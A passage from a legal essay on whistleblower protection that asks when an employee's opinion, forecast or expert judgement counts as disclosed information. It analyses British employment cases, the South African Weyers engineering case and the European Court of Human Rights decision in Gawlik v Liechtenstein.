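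This gives some protection to opinions, but the facts of the case favoured Watkinson. The legal advice was an opinion that a court might reject, but it was also a fact that a barrister had given it, and the board had the document in its papers. The judges didn't discuss what would have happened if Watkinson, who was not acting as a lawyer, had offered the same view of the statute as his own.

In *Western Union Payment Services Ltd v Anastasiou* (2014), the worker himself gave the opinion, and it included numerical estimates. On calls in February and April 2010, Western Union's executives told investment analysts that the company expected to add 10,000 retail locations in Europe by the end of the year. At the time of the April call, fewer than 1,000 were active. In July, Anastasiou, a senior member of the sales team responsible, spoke to a company investigator who was looking into a colleague's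 complaint about the figures. He put the chance of reaching the target at 30 per cent with the existing sales force, or 70 per cent if the company outsourced sales. He also said that 700 shops in one chain should not count towards the target.

The investigator's notes recorded only the 70 per cent, so the company argued that Anastasiou had agreed that success was more likely than not. The employment tribunal preferred his version. It found he had disclosed that the target was unlikely to be met at the time the executives described it, and that the shops should not count. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that this was information. Lewis and Bowers explain that the estimate came from his experience and knowledge of what was happening in the business. His win did not stand, however, because the employment tribunal had not found that the people who later treated him badly knew about the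 interview.

Anastasiou's forecast was evidence for an allegation about the past, that executives had given investors a misleading picture in February and April. His claim therefore did not depend on whether Western Union reached 10,000 locations. His estimate of a 30 per cent chance could help him because it contradicted what the company had said in public.

### Kilraine and the end of the dichotomy

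Karen Kilraine managed projects to raise standards in schools for the London borough of Wandsworth. She had complained about colleagues over several years, and in 2010 the council suspended her on charges of making unfounded allegations. It dismissed her in 2011 after the government cut its funding. The tribunal accepted that redundancy was the reason, but she also claimed that the council had mistreated her because of protected disclosures. The Court of Appeal considered two of these alleged disclosures.

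In a December 2009 letter, Kilraine wrote that there had been "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining", all of which she had documented. In a June 2010 email, she told a human resources officer that she had reported a safeguarding issue, a concern about children's welfare, to her line manager at a meeting. She wrote that the manager had not supported her and had said that she could not comment because she was never at the school during the day.

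The employment tribunal struck out both statements before hearing witnesses, because it thought they contained allegations and no information. Mr Justice Langstaff, in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, said this was the wrong question, because section 43B does not contrast information with allegation and people usually mix the two. If a statement conveys information, it does not matter that it is also an allegation.

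Langstaff still thought the 2009 letter failed. He took the word "inappropriate" out of the sentence and found nothing specific left. This is a good test of a value judgement because it separates what the speaker saw from what she thought of it. If someone says that a hospital's "disgraceful" wards have gone two weeks without cleaning, removing the adjective still leaves a specific fact. Apart from the sidelining, Kilraine did not say in her letter what anyone had done.

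Lord Justice Sales (2018), in *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB*, agreed with Langstaff on both points. He read "information" together with the words that follow it, so a worker must convey information that tends to show a listed wrong. A statement needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of doing this, and the tribunal judges whether it has enough in the light of all the facts. Sales defended the result in *Geduld* because the solicitors' letter had too little factual content, but he said the passage about the hospital had confused people. The summary at the head of the law report had made the confusion worse by suggesting a rigid distinction between information and allegation.

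This test has no fixed minimum, because how much detail a worker needs depends on the wrong she is reporting. "The fire exit on the second floor is locked" is enough to show a danger, but a claim that a hospital's staffing model will lead to avoidable deaths needs much more detail. The test also has no separate category for opinions. A tribunal has to decide whether the content of an opinion, together with any accompanying facts, could point to a listed wrong.

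### How context supplies missing facts

Sales reused the hospital example to show why context matters. Suppose a worker takes her manager to a ward, points at used needles lying around and says, "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements". The same words failed in *Geduld*, but here they qualify, because the manager can see from the needles and her gesture what she means.

This is useful to specialists, who often write to people who have seen the same data. A colleague who ran the tests may understand a short email saying "these results mean we should stop" that would mean nothing to a judge. Under section 43L(3) of the Act, bringing information to the attention of someone who already knows it also counts as disclosing it. Such a provision would have helped Sanders, because the American judges held it against him that his employer already knew about the missing badges.

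The worker has to explain the context when she brings the claim, so that the employer can dispute it. Kilraine's lawyers argued that her letter was part of a long series of messages that might contain the missing details. But they never identified the messages or the facts, even at the Court of Appeal hearing. Lewis and Bowers note that the letter itself mentioned incidents she had documented, and that an earlier decision, *Norbrook Laboratories v Shaw* (2014), had allowed a worker to rely on several communications together. If the claim had been properly prepared, the letter might therefore have counted as a disclosure of information.

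The 2010 email failed for another reason. It had enough factual content, since it reported what the line manager had said at a particular meeting, but those facts did not tend to show a breach of a legal obligation. By the time of her first appeal, Kilraine was relying on duties in the Children Act 2004 and the Education Act 2002, which require a council to make general arrangements for protecting children. A manager's unhelpfulness at one meeting does not show that the council had no such arrangements. The judges also found nothing to suggest that Kilraine had any relevant legal duty in mind when she wrote the email. A barrister's view of the law had succeeded in *Watkinson* because it connected more clearly with a breach than Kilraine's facts did.

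The requirement to have a duty in mind is stricter than the rule in *Mehlman*, where the New Jersey judges let an employee's lawyers find the source of public policy afterwards. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2017), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that a worker need not identify the obligation precisely, but must believe more than that the conduct was wrong. Conduct can be immoral or contrary to guidance without being unlawful. Lewis and Bowers object that *Eiger* is hard to reconcile with *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), in which the Court of Appeal let workers justify their belief that a disclosure was in the public interest with reasons they had not thought of at the time. A worker who reports a danger to health avoids this problem because she does not have to show that the danger breaks any law.

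### Did "information" do too much work?

In his article *Whistleblowing*, Martin Fodder, the barrister who represented Anastasiou, called *Geduld* the "high point of a restrictive approach". Lewis and Bowers think the Court of Appeal did not retreat far enough from that approach. They would have held that Kilraine's 2009 letter did contain information, because it said she believed colleagues had bullied and sidelined her and that named people had tolerated it. In their view she would still have lost, because a statement that general could not support a reasonable belief in a listed wrong. They think the amount of detail matters only to whether such a belief is reasonable, and that "information" should not be a separate obstacle.

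Lewis and Bowers also think Sales went too far in the other direction in one passage. He suggested that if a worker genuinely believes her information shows a wrong, and it is specific enough to be capable of showing it, the belief will probably be reasonable. They reply that a detailed statement can still rest on poor grounds. If a worker discloses an opinion, the tribunal should ask whether she really held it and whether it was reasonable to hold it in her position. They are right, and this is particularly important for forecasts, because someone can predict which component of a reactor will fail, and on what day, without having any reason to expect a failure.

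Their wider reading of "information" would mean more full hearings for employers, but fewer experts would lose because they had written a short email. A tribunal can often decide from a letter alone whether it contains enough detail, but it usually needs to hear evidence to decide what an engineer could reasonably have believed.

### "Likely" and the 10 per cent risk

Section 43B covers wrongs that are "likely" to happen. The main decision on that word, which is older than *Geduld*, concerned Kraus, a consultant hired through the firm Penna to help its client Syltone with redundancies. According to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, he told one of Syltone's directors that the planned redundancies could breach employment law and leave the company open to unfair dismissal claims. Syltone soon let him go, citing his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm. Personnel Today's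 *This week's case round-up* reported that the tribunal struck out his claim because it had no reasonable prospect of success.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld that decision in *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another* (2003, reported in 2004). It read "likely" as probable, or more probable than not, so a possibility or risk of a breach was not enough. Kraus had said only that Syltone "could" break the law.

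On this reading, a worker who reports a 10 per cent risk that her employer will break the law has no protection, however serious the breach would be. *Kraus* sets the same threshold for a late payslip as for a poisoned reservoir, whereas the factors in Teresa Chambers's case at least allow a judge to weigh the gravity of the harm.

The wording on health and safety is broader. The information must tend to show that somebody "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", and a person can be endangered without being injured. If the bridge inspector puts the chance that the girder will fail this winter at 10 per cent, it will probably hold, but the people driving over it are in danger today. She can therefore rely on "is being endangered", and the meaning of "likely" does not matter. If she instead warns of a 10 per cent chance that a contractor will fit the wrong steel next year, nobody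 is in danger yet and probably nobody will be, so *Kraus* would exclude the warning.

Although *Kraus* concerned a legal obligation, a cautious tribunal might apply its threshold to the collapse itself. That would be a poor reading of the statute, because it treats "endangered" as if it meant "harmed". The inspector might also be able to show a present breach of the law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers, as far as is reasonably practicable, to avoid exposing the public to risks. If keeping lorries off the bridge is cheap, leaving it open may already be a breach, even if the girder never fails.

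Later decisions have helped workers more on the "reasonable belief" requirement than on the meaning of "likely". The Employment Appeal Tribunal had also held in *Kraus* that a worker could not rely on a reasonable belief in a legal duty that did not exist. The Court of Appeal rejected that in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), so a reasonable mistake about the law no longer defeats a claim. A reasonable mistake about a probability should not defeat one either. If a worker reasonably estimates the chance of a breach at 60 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, her information could still tend to show a likely breach. A better-informed colleague who correctly estimates 10 per cent would fail, so the rule can leave the worker with the more accurate estimate worse off.

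A lower threshold is arguable. In *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), a disability discrimination case, the House of Lords read "likely" as meaning that something could well happen. The statute was different and had a different purpose, and a 10 per cent chance might not satisfy even that test. But the decision, which came after *Kraus*, shows that "likely" does not always mean more than 50 per cent in British employment law.

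### What an expert can reasonably believe

The Employment Appeal Tribunal considered how expertise affects whether a belief is reasonable in *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board*, reported in 2012, which concerned a hospital doctor's accusations against colleagues. Judge McMullen imagined a healthy young man who dies during a routine operation. A lay person might reasonably think that somebody had been negligent, while an experienced surgeon who knew the risks of the procedure and what had happened at the operating table might have no reasonable basis for thinking so.

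So the standard is objective but takes account of what the particular worker knows. Insiders' views deserve respect, because they understand their organisations better than outsiders do. But the judge also expected a consultant to look at the available material, including the patient's records, before accusing anyone. The American disinterested-observer test is similar. Korashi lost because the tribunal found that he had not acted in good faith. Parliament removed the good faith condition in 2013, so that finding would not defeat his claim today.

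Someone without the relevant expertise can rely on another person's, as Watkinson did with a barrister. In a more recent case that reached the Employment Appeal Tribunal (National Archives, 2024), an employment tribunal had found that a worker was likely to establish a reasonable belief in a legal breach because of advice from a regulator. That finding was preliminary and concerned the worker's belief, so it does not settle when an opinion counts as information.

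Expertise helps to show that a belief was reasonable, but under the *Kilraine* test the statement itself must have enough factual content. The bridge inspector might write only, "In my professional opinion the north girder is unsafe." She identifies a structure and a danger, and because her manager knows her qualifications, her words carry more weight than a passer-by's. On Lewis and Bowers's view, that could be enough. An employer would answer that she has disclosed a conclusion and left out the crack. None of the British decisions discussed here settles whether such an opinion qualifies, though a South African court, applying nearly identical wording, accepted an engineer's professional opinion as information.

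## City of Tshwane v. Engineering Council of South Africa: a professional opinion accepted as information

South Africa's Protected Disclosures Act of 2000 uses almost the same words as Britain's section 43B, including "information", "tends to show" and "likely", but the information must concern the conduct of the employer or another employee. In 2009 the Supreme Court of Appeal applied those words to an electrical engineer's warning that his employer was about to put incompetent people into dangerous jobs. All five judges held that his professional opinion counted as information under the Act.

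### The control centre

Adrianus Weyers, a registered professional engineer with a master's degree, managed the power control centre of Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. In *City of Tshwane Metropolitan Municipality v Engineering Council of South Africa* (2009), the Supreme Court of Appeal took the facts from documents and from evidence that the city no longer disputed.

Weyers's system operators switched live equipment at up to 132,000 volts. Electricians in the city's depots worked at lower voltages, generally on lines that an operator had certified as dead. An operator's mistake could black out a suburb or the whole municipality, while a mistake at a depot might cut off twenty customers. In 2005 the centre had 13 operators for 48 posts. They worked more than 60 hours of overtime a month, and sometimes 100, and the city blamed exhaustion for accidents. In February it let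 Weyers recruit a foreman and eight more operators.

Weyers and three of his staff wrote a test for the foreman's job. A recruitment manager told them the questions were the right type. They then used the test for the operators too, because Weyers thought the technical and safety requirements were the same. One of his subordinates thought the standard might be too high. Four of the 13 applicants scored above 40 per cent and made the shortlist.

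All four were white, as were all the existing foremen and operators. The human resources department objected that the list would not help the city meet its goals under the Employment Equity Act, which promotes the appointment of people from groups that had suffered discrimination. In May the two sides reached a compromise in which the city would appoint the four and advertise the other four posts again. Fifteen employment equity candidates then sat the test, and only one reached 40 per cent, even after Weyers added ten points to each score.

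The compromise ended in August, when a new general manager, Benny Mahlangu, took control of appointments. He announced that the city would consider only employment equity candidates and that Weyers would have no part in testing them. Weyers asked the Engineering Council, the statutory body that deals with misconduct by engineers, what his duties were. The Council advised that he would be guilty of misconduct if he took part in appointing people whose lack of skill, in his judgement, might create safety risks. It also advised that he would have to report it if the city forced him to do so.

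On 29 August Mahlangu proposed to shortlist all the black applicants and nobody else. Their unadjusted scores ranged from 2.22 to 32.2 per cent. Weyers refused to sign the shortlist and said he would have to write to the Department of Labour. By his account, which the city did not rebut, Mahlangu answered, "You can write a letter. I don't care." Mahlangu also said that Eskom, the national electricity company, would train the recruits. Weyers checked the next day and found that nobody had arranged any training.

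### The letter and the charge

Weyers sent his letter on 31 August 2005 to the head of the electricity department, with copies to Mahlangu, the municipal manager, the Department of Labour and the Engineering Council. Much of it was narrative, explaining how the test worked, who had approved it, and how the people choosing the shortlist had disregarded the results. He also mentioned the plan to train the recruits at Eskom, and said nobody had made the arrangements or found the money.

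Weyers's warning was a matter of judgement. He wrote that shortlisting the least competent candidates was not in the city's interest, and that in his "Professional opinion" the process "could" contravene a list of Acts, collective agreements and codes. He said the centre needed people who could do the work immediately without endangering themselves, their colleagues or the public. He also asked the city to withdraw his appointment under the Occupational Health and Safety Act.

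The city suspended Weyers in November. It eventually dropped every charge except copying the letter to the two outside bodies without permission, and found him guilty of that. With the Engineering Council's support, he persuaded the High Court in Pretoria to forbid any punishment, and the city appealed.

Judge Wallis, who wrote the judgment, declined to say whether Weyers or Mahlangu had the better policy on appointments. He said that the case was not about the application of the Employment Equity Act, and that the two men had approached the problem with different priorities. The ruling protected Weyers for reporting a danger and did not endorse his view that the city should have hired the top scorers. A court that fully agreed with Mahlangu's aims could also have protected Weyers.

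### The precedent the city relied on

The city argued that the letter contained only Weyers's opinion that incompetent people were about to get the jobs, and that an opinion is not information. It cited *Communication Workers Union & Others v Mobile Telephone Networks (Pty) Ltd*, a 2003 Labour Court decision that was one of the first on the Act. According to Gary Watkins's summary, an employee of MTN, a mobile phone company, believed that a single recruitment agency was supplying all his office's temporary staff. He sent colleagues emails suggesting that the arrangement was irregular, and MTN suspended him and charged him with insinuating that its managers were corrupt.

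The Labour Court held that he had disclosed only one piece of information, that the office used a single agency. It held that the rest was "a subjective opinion" and not information under the Act. He had also ignored MTN's procedure for reporting wrongdoing, and the court held that this alone meant the Act did not protect him.

Wallis wrote in a footnote that "the judgment is wrong" to the extent that the Labour Court had held in the MTN case that a subjective opinion cannot be information. This correction leaves the result of that case largely intact, because the employee could have lost without any rule about opinions. He reported the use of one agency, which is not improper in itself and so did not tend to show a wrong, and his suspicion gave nobody a reason to think otherwise.

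### A state of mind as a fact

Wallis began his answer to the city by saying that a person's opinion "is itself a fact". He quoted Lord Justice Bowen, who said in the 1885 English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". In that case, company directors had raised loans from the public by misstating what they meant to do with the money. Bowen meant that people who lie about their intentions are lying about a fact, which a court can establish from evidence.

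Bowen was right that a person's state of mind is a fact, but that helps Weyers only a little. It establishes that Weyers thought the applicants incompetent, which nobody doubted, and leaves open whether they were. Goode's claim had failed in Britain because his disgust at the redundancy plan showed only his state of mind.

On Bowen's reasoning, every sincere opinion can count as information, but few will qualify for protection on that basis alone. As with the bridge inspector and the toll collector, it matters who holds the opinion. Wallis specified that this was the state of mind of Weyers, who ran the centre and was responsible under his contract and the safety legislation for its machinery and staff.

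Treating the opinion purely as a fact about the speaker would also make another condition in the Act ineffective. A person who reports to an outside body under section 9 must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. If the information were only "I believe these candidates are incompetent", every sincere speaker would meet that condition, because people are seldom mistaken about what they believe. To give the condition a purpose, judges must apply it to the content of the belief. Wallis did not have to address this, because the city's counsel conceded that Weyers's belief was reasonable.

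### Facts that only an expert can find

The stronger argument in the same paragraph is that an opinion often concerns a fact that can be determined only from the views of a suitably qualified expert. For example, whether someone has the skill to switch a high-voltage network is a question of fact, but nobody can observe the answer before the person starts work. An employer has to rely on tests and on the assessment of people who know the job.

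This means Weyers was giving the best evidence then available about the applicants, as well as reporting his own opinion.

The argument does not cover every opinion that an expert holds. Weyers's view that the city should set operators a demanding standard was partly a value judgement about how much risk to accept in return for filling posts quickly or making the workforce more representative. An expert's test can rank the applicants, but the employer has to choose the pass mark. Weyers's own suggestions left room for compromise. When the first applicants did badly, he suggested interviewing all eight who had scored above 31 per cent, though he warned that they might be "a huge risk". In early August he suggested shortlisting the top six employment equity candidates.

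The scores help here because some were so low. Reasonable engineers could disagree about a candidate who scored 32 per cent, particularly on a test written for foremen, but it is much harder to imagine one who would trust a candidate with 2 per cent to switch live equipment without further training. The human resources department had also seen and accepted the test before anyone knew the results, so the city could not easily claim that Weyers had designed it to exclude particular people.

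But Weyers left the scores out of his letter and wrote only that some of the people on the shortlist "scored worst in the tests". The Department of Labour could not have learned from this whether the lowest mark was 2 per cent or 60. He did report that a test existed, that the department responsible had approved it, and that managers had decided to ignore the results, so an inspector could have asked for the papers. These details would probably satisfy even the British requirement of "sufficient factual content and specificity". Because the letter included them, the judges did not have to decide whether a bare sentence such as "these candidates are incompetent" would have been enough.

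Weyers was also predicting harm that would occur only if the city appointed people from the shortlist, their training fell through or proved too short, and somebody then made a mistake at the switches. The New Jersey judges had counted a similar chain of events against Grace Pierce, but Wallis did not count it against Weyers. He held that appointing someone without the necessary skills would be likely to endanger people, and noted that the city itself had stated in its advertisement for the post that lives were at risk.

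He did not discuss how likely the training was to happen, which was the weakest part of the forecast. Weyers had checked this and reported what he found in his letter. Between writing the letter and being suspended, Weyers helped to interview candidates, and the city chose six from the employment equity group on the understanding that they would undergo training. That may have removed much of the danger, but he was still protected, because protection under the Act depends on what he had reason to believe when he wrote the letter.

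### The fear of silence

Wallis also objected to the consequences of the city's reading, which he called "narrow and parsimonious". He thought it could let employers use the threat of discipline to stop workers from expressing honest opinions. He wrote that the result would be "a culture of silence", when Parliament had wanted openness. South African courts must give full weight to constitutional values when they interpret legislation, and he counted accountable and transparent government among those values.

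This is a good reason to read "information" generously, but it does not help a court tell a useful warning from an insult. An employer in MTN's position could argue that an accusation of corruption emailed to much of the staff may ruin an innocent manager. *The Protection of Whistle-Blowers in the Fight Against Fraud and Corruption* (Botha, 2010) quotes a Labour Court ruling that the Act does not license "unsubstantiated and disparaging remarks" about employers. The employee in that case had turned down a chance to explain her claims.

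Wallis's wording gives a partial answer. He was concerned about opinions expressed "to those entitled to know" of them. The Department of Labour inspects workplaces for safety, and the Engineering Council regulates the professional conduct that Weyers had asked it about. Both could use Weyers's opinion without publishing or accepting it.

### Disagreement as information

The city made its argument about disagreement in relation to a different requirement. One way to justify an outside disclosure under section 9 is to show that the worker had already given the employer substantially the same information and that the employer had done nothing within a reasonable time. The city said that Weyers had disclosed nothing to it earlier, because it had always known his view. It also said that the letter merely reflected a disagreement, and that a disagreement is not a disclosure.

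Wallis answered the city's claim about knowledge with an example. Suppose an employee tells the managing director that the company is paying bribes, not knowing that the director authorised them. On the city's argument, the employee would have disclosed nothing, because the director already knew, and so could never go on to tell, with protection, the customer whose contracts the bribes had secured.

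On the other claim, he held that the disagreement was itself "a most important item of information". A skilled engineer in charge of the centre disagreed with management and human resources over the abilities of the people who would soon operate it. Knowing this, the Department of Labour might carry out a safety inspection, and the Engineering Council might step in to protect the public and its member.

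A practical test of information is therefore whether the recipient could act on it, so the same words may be more useful to an outsider than to a colleague. The city's managers already knew that Weyers disagreed with them, but the two outside bodies might never have found out. The American judges rejected David Sanders's "single expression of a difference of opinion" about a severity grade, which he had voiced to his own plant manager. Wallis's reasoning would not necessarily have protected Sanders, but a report to a regulator that two departments could not agree on the grade would have been closer to Weyers's letter.

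The weakness of the argument is that an outsider who learns only that two people disagree does not know which of them is right. If one careful engineer thinks a transformer is safe and another thinks it is not, their disagreement shows that the question is open, but not that anyone is likely to be hurt. A disagreement tends to show a danger when there is some reason to trust the worried side more.

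Weyers's case supplied that reason. His opponents spoke for management and human resources, and they proposed to train the low scorers later. The judgment doesn't record anyone claiming that the low scorers could already do the work. Weyers's immediate superior, Booysen, shared his concerns. In *Pierce*, by contrast, the supervisor who disagreed with her about saccharin was also a doctor. Under the South African reasoning, Pierce could have said that her disagreement with him was information, but she would still have had to persuade a court that it tended to show a danger to patients.

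### The conditions that do the filtering

If opinions can be information, the Act's other conditions have to exclude the bad ones. Weyers took his opinion outside his employer, so the judges applied section 9, which required him to meet a demanding set of conditions.

| Condition for a disclosure under section 9 | How Weyers met it |
|---|---|
| Reason to believe that the information tends to show a listed wrong | Test results, his knowledge of the work and the city's decision to disregard the test |
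| Good faith | Conceded by the city |
| Reasonable belief that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true | Conceded by the city |
| No personal gain, apart from a reward that the law provides | Conceded by the city |
| One of several further grounds, including an earlier disclosure that the employer did not act on, or an exceptionally serious wrong | Disputed, but the court found that he met both of these |
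| Disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances | Not seriously disputed; both recipients had an obvious interest |

The conditions on good faith and personal gain concern motive. They would exclude an engineer who warned about a rival's design to win the contract, but they have no bearing on whether the warning is sound. The requirement of reasonable belief does concern soundness, and it would matter most if two qualified people disagreed. Before the hearing ended, the city stopped disputing that Weyers's belief was reasonable, so the judges could praise his sincerity without deciding how much evidence an expert needs.

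The concession was probably unavoidable. Wallis described the city's main affidavit as full of vague, evasive and in many cases untruthful denials, and the city's counsel could not support the attack on Weyers's honesty. The employee's opinion prevailed partly because the employer offered no competing expert, as in *Mehlman*, where Mobil never contested the toxicologist's view of benzene. With better preparation, the city might have called another engineer to say that the pass mark was too high, or a trainer to say how quickly a low scorer could learn the job.

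Weyers also strengthened his position on almost every condition by asking his professional body for advice before he wrote, telling management what it had said, and warning Mahlangu that a letter would follow. Pierce had relied on her own reading of the Hippocratic oath, whereas Weyers could point to specific advice that silence would be misconduct. That advice helped to show that he was acting from duty and that the Engineering Council was a proper recipient.

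### Later South African cases

Three years later, in *State Information Technology Agency Ltd v Sekgobela* (2012), an employer made a similar argument before the Labour Appeal Court and lost. Pasela Sekgobela, a programme manager at a state technology company, had sent the Public Protector, an official who investigates misconduct in government, a letter and some 75 pages of documents about purchasing that he thought broke the company's rules. The company said that this was neither information nor a disclosure. Judge Mlambo, who had sat on the Tshwane appeal, held that the test was whether the employee acted in good faith and reasonably believed there was wrongdoing, whatever the recipient thought of the report. He did not cite the Tshwane judgment, but he cited the MTN decision for the point that an employee need not prove that the information is true, so the MTN decision kept some authority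 after the correction.

Sekgobela had documents, so his case reveals little about bare opinions. A closer example is an employee who passed on a lawyer's opinion that her employer had obtained. The Labour Court protected her, according to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *What is protected and when?*. On appeal, the judges accepted that she reasonably believed what the lawyer had written. But Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Employment Alert* (2014) reported that they found a lack of good faith because she had told the official who received the opinion to keep it confidential, and the recipient of a protected disclosure is expected to act on it. They also thought the disclosure unreasonable. Her claim failed on the conditions about motive and circumstances, not because the document was an opinion.

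The outcome of a case about Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town depended on reasonable belief. Johan Beaurain, an electrician there, became convinced that the air conditioning was drawing foul air from broken toilets on the service floors and blowing it into the wards. He wrote to the doctor in charge of staff health, Helga Antonissen. She inspected one of the areas with a nurse and a safety officer, found no excessive dust or sewage, and concluded that the area posed no health hazard. Beaurain posted photographs and accusations on Facebook, defied two written instructions to stop, and lost his job in 2010.

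In the Labour Court's *Beaurain v Martin N.O. and Others* (2014), the judge found Beaurain an honest witness who "believed passionately" in what he said. By the first of Wallis's arguments, that belief was a fact. The belief did not help him, because Antonissen testified that the toilets could not spread bacteria through the ventilation, and the judge held that his refusal to accept her replies was not rational. He had also made claims well outside his trade, including that HIV tests were invalid. The judge added that the dirty toilets were well known in the hospital and so could not be "disclosed". This is hard to reconcile with Wallis's example of the bribes, since in both cases the employer already knew.

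The ruling suggests how a court might treat a worker's technical opinion when the employer has an expert of its own. Beaurain's case is easy because he was an electrician disputing a doctor's view of infection, and the doctor had gone to look. The same reasoning would be dangerous in a dispute between two engineers, because an employer could make almost any warning unreasonable by commissioning a reply and pointing out that the worker had not accepted it. Weyers got no reply when he wrote to his managers on 25 August to question their decision to set the test results aside.

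## Gawlik v. Liechtenstein and the EU directive: suspicion and value judgement in Europe

The South African judges protected Adrianus Weyers by reading "information" widely enough to include his opinion. An employee who relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not need to argue that an opinion is information, because the article protects the freedom to hold opinions as well as to impart information and ideas. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have signed the Convention, asks whether a punishment for speaking was "necessary in a democratic society". A hospital doctor in Liechtenstein lost on that question in 2021 because he had not checked his suspicion before he reported it.

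### Facts and value judgements under Article 10

The Court developed its approach to opinions in defamation cases. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), Austrian courts had fined a journalist for calling the Chancellor's conduct immoral and undignified, because he had not proved that it was. The Court held that value judgements, unlike facts, cannot be proved, so requiring proof of them infringes the freedom to hold opinions. Later decisions, including *Jerusalem v. Austria* (2001), added that a value judgement still needs a sufficient factual basis, and a state may be justified in punishing a speaker who had none.

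Under this doctrine, the bridge inspector would need some factual support for calling the risk from the north girder "unacceptable", such as her two measurements of the crack, but she would not have to prove that it is. Her forecast that the girder will fail within two winters is not neatly a statement of fact or a value judgement, because it is a claim about facts that nobody can prove in time. It would be sensible to ask her for a factual basis, as with a value judgement.

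When an employee passes confidential information to outsiders, the judges also consider her duty of loyalty to her employer. Since *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) they have weighed six criteria: whether she had another channel for reporting, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the harm to the employer, her good faith, and the severity of the punishment. Authenticity is the most important criterion for suspicions and opinions, because it determines how much support a claim needed when she made it.

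### Ten patients and two sets of files

Lothar Gawlik became deputy chief physician for internal medicine at Liechtenstein's only public hospital in June 2013. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), another doctor there told him in 2014 that there had been an unusual rise in deaths. On 9 September Gawlik searched the electronic records and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded from the notes that his superior, Dr H., had practised active euthanasia, deliberately ending their lives.

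The president of a parliamentary oversight committee, who had received anonymous complaints about the hospital, had asked to see Gawlik that same day. Gawlik told him about the suspicion and, two days later, followed his advice to go to the public prosecutor. On 19 September he reported six more deaths and told the police that the patients had died soon after starting morphine, that some records gave no sign of pain, and that the notes described the treatment only as "supportive".

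Doctors also use morphine to relieve pain and breathlessness in people who are already dying, so Gawlik's inference depended heavily on what the electronic records left out. He knew those records were incomplete, but he did not consult the paper files, which held the full account of each patient's condition and were available to him at any time.

The vice-president of the hospital's foundation board read the paper files, questioned Dr H. and found no mistake in the use of morphine. The hospital suspended Gawlik on 26 September and dismissed him without notice on 17 October. A Swiss specialist hired by the hospital and an Austrian one appointed by the investigating judge both concluded the patients had died of their illnesses. The Swiss specialist thought some prescriptions "without upper limit" might have been unnecessary, though nobody had given such doses, and the Austrian recommended better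 documentation. The authorities dropped the case against Dr H. in December 2014. Two years later they also dropped a case against Gawlik for false accusation.

Gawlik sued the hospital for about 600,000 Swiss francs. The Court of Appeal awarded him 125,000 in unpaid salary, reasoning that the prosecutor's decision to open proceedings confirmed that his suspicion had some foundation. The Supreme Court reversed this, and the Constitutional Court rejected his complaint. It accepted that his suspicions were understandable from the electronic files alone, but thought he had acted irresponsibly by not checking the paper ones.

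### The duty to verify

In Strasbourg, seven judges unanimously found no violation of Article 10, although most of the criteria favoured Gawlik. They accepted that a suspicion of repeated killings in a public hospital was of considerable public interest, that he believed what he reported, and that he had no improper motive. In their view, he did not have to go first to Dr H. or to the hospital's anonymous reporting system, which Dr H. had once run alone. They left open whether he should have tried the director or the board. They recognised that he had suffered the heaviest penalty in employment law, that his family had to leave the country because he was about to lose his residence permit, and that his dismissal must have discouraged other hospital staff from reporting.

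The remaining factors were authenticity and the harm to the hospital and Dr H., and the weight of the harm depended on authenticity. The judges held that because Gawlik had not sufficiently verified his suspicion, the public interest in hearing it could not outweigh the damage to both reputations. If he had read the paper files and still reasonably suspected a crime, the same damage would have weighed much less.

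The judges' reasoning on authenticity had two steps. The first, that the allegation was clearly wrong and "thus did not have a sufficient factual basis", was weak, because a claim can have a good basis when somebody makes it and still turn out to be wrong. The judges acknowledged this in the next paragraph, where they wrote that Article 10 may also cover information that later proves wrong. The second and more important step was that a mistaken employee keeps her protection only if she carefully verified the information "to the extent permitted by the circumstances". Gawlik was a senior doctor with access to the files, the accusation was grave, and reading the files would not have taken long.

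### The argument against it

The duty to verify requires people with suspicions to do part of the investigator's work. Gawlik took his accusation to a prosecutor rather than publishing it. The prosecutor had a duty of confidentiality and the power to seize the paper files, and police seized them a week later. Gawlik argued that his employer would have noticed him reading them. If Dr H. had been killing patients, Gawlik's search could have alerted him, and the judges did not answer that point. They answered the argument that the matter was urgent by saying that the check would have been quick.

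Liechtenstein's own legislation also encouraged doctors to report while they still had only suspicions. Its Physicians' Act requires them to notify the public health authorities of findings that "give rise to suspicions" that a crime caused a death or serious injury. Gawlik said he went to the prosecutor partly to comply with the Act, although it directs doctors to the health authorities. Doctors who delay reporting to rule out innocent explanations may breach the Act, but they may lose their jobs if they report at once.

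The judges treated their test as equivalent to the guidance of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, which protects anyone with "reasonable grounds" to believe that a report was accurate. But the two tests can give different results. If the paper files had been as ambiguous as the electronic ones, Gawlik's belief would have been just as reasonable without reading them, yet on a strict view of the duty to verify, he would still have failed to meet it. The difference hardly matters in his actual case, because the Liechtenstein courts found that he would have seen his mistake immediately if he had read the paper files.

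Gawlik would probably have lost in other countries too. American judges treat federal employees as knowing any facts they could easily have found out, and the British judge in *Korashi* expected a consultant to look at a patient's records before accusing a colleague. A lack of evidence in a record that one knows to be incomplete is a poor reason to accuse somebody of murder. The objection to the rule is therefore more convincing than the objection to the outcome, because the rule could do more harm where checking is slow, risky or impossible.

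A forecast often cannot be verified when it is made. An engineer who warns that a dam will fail next year can at most verify the inputs to her forecast, such as the flood records and the capacity of the spillway. The words "to the extent permitted by the circumstances" allow for this limit. They should also excuse an employee from checking data that her employer will not let her see.

Gawlik could not take the dispute further. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Offener Brief an die Große Kammer des EGMR* (2021), a German support group's page about an open letter on the case, reported that the Court had refused to refer the case to the Grand Chamber, its highest formation. The refusal did not endorse the judgment, because the panel that decides on referrals accepts only about 5 per cent of requests and does not vote on whether it agrees with the judgment.

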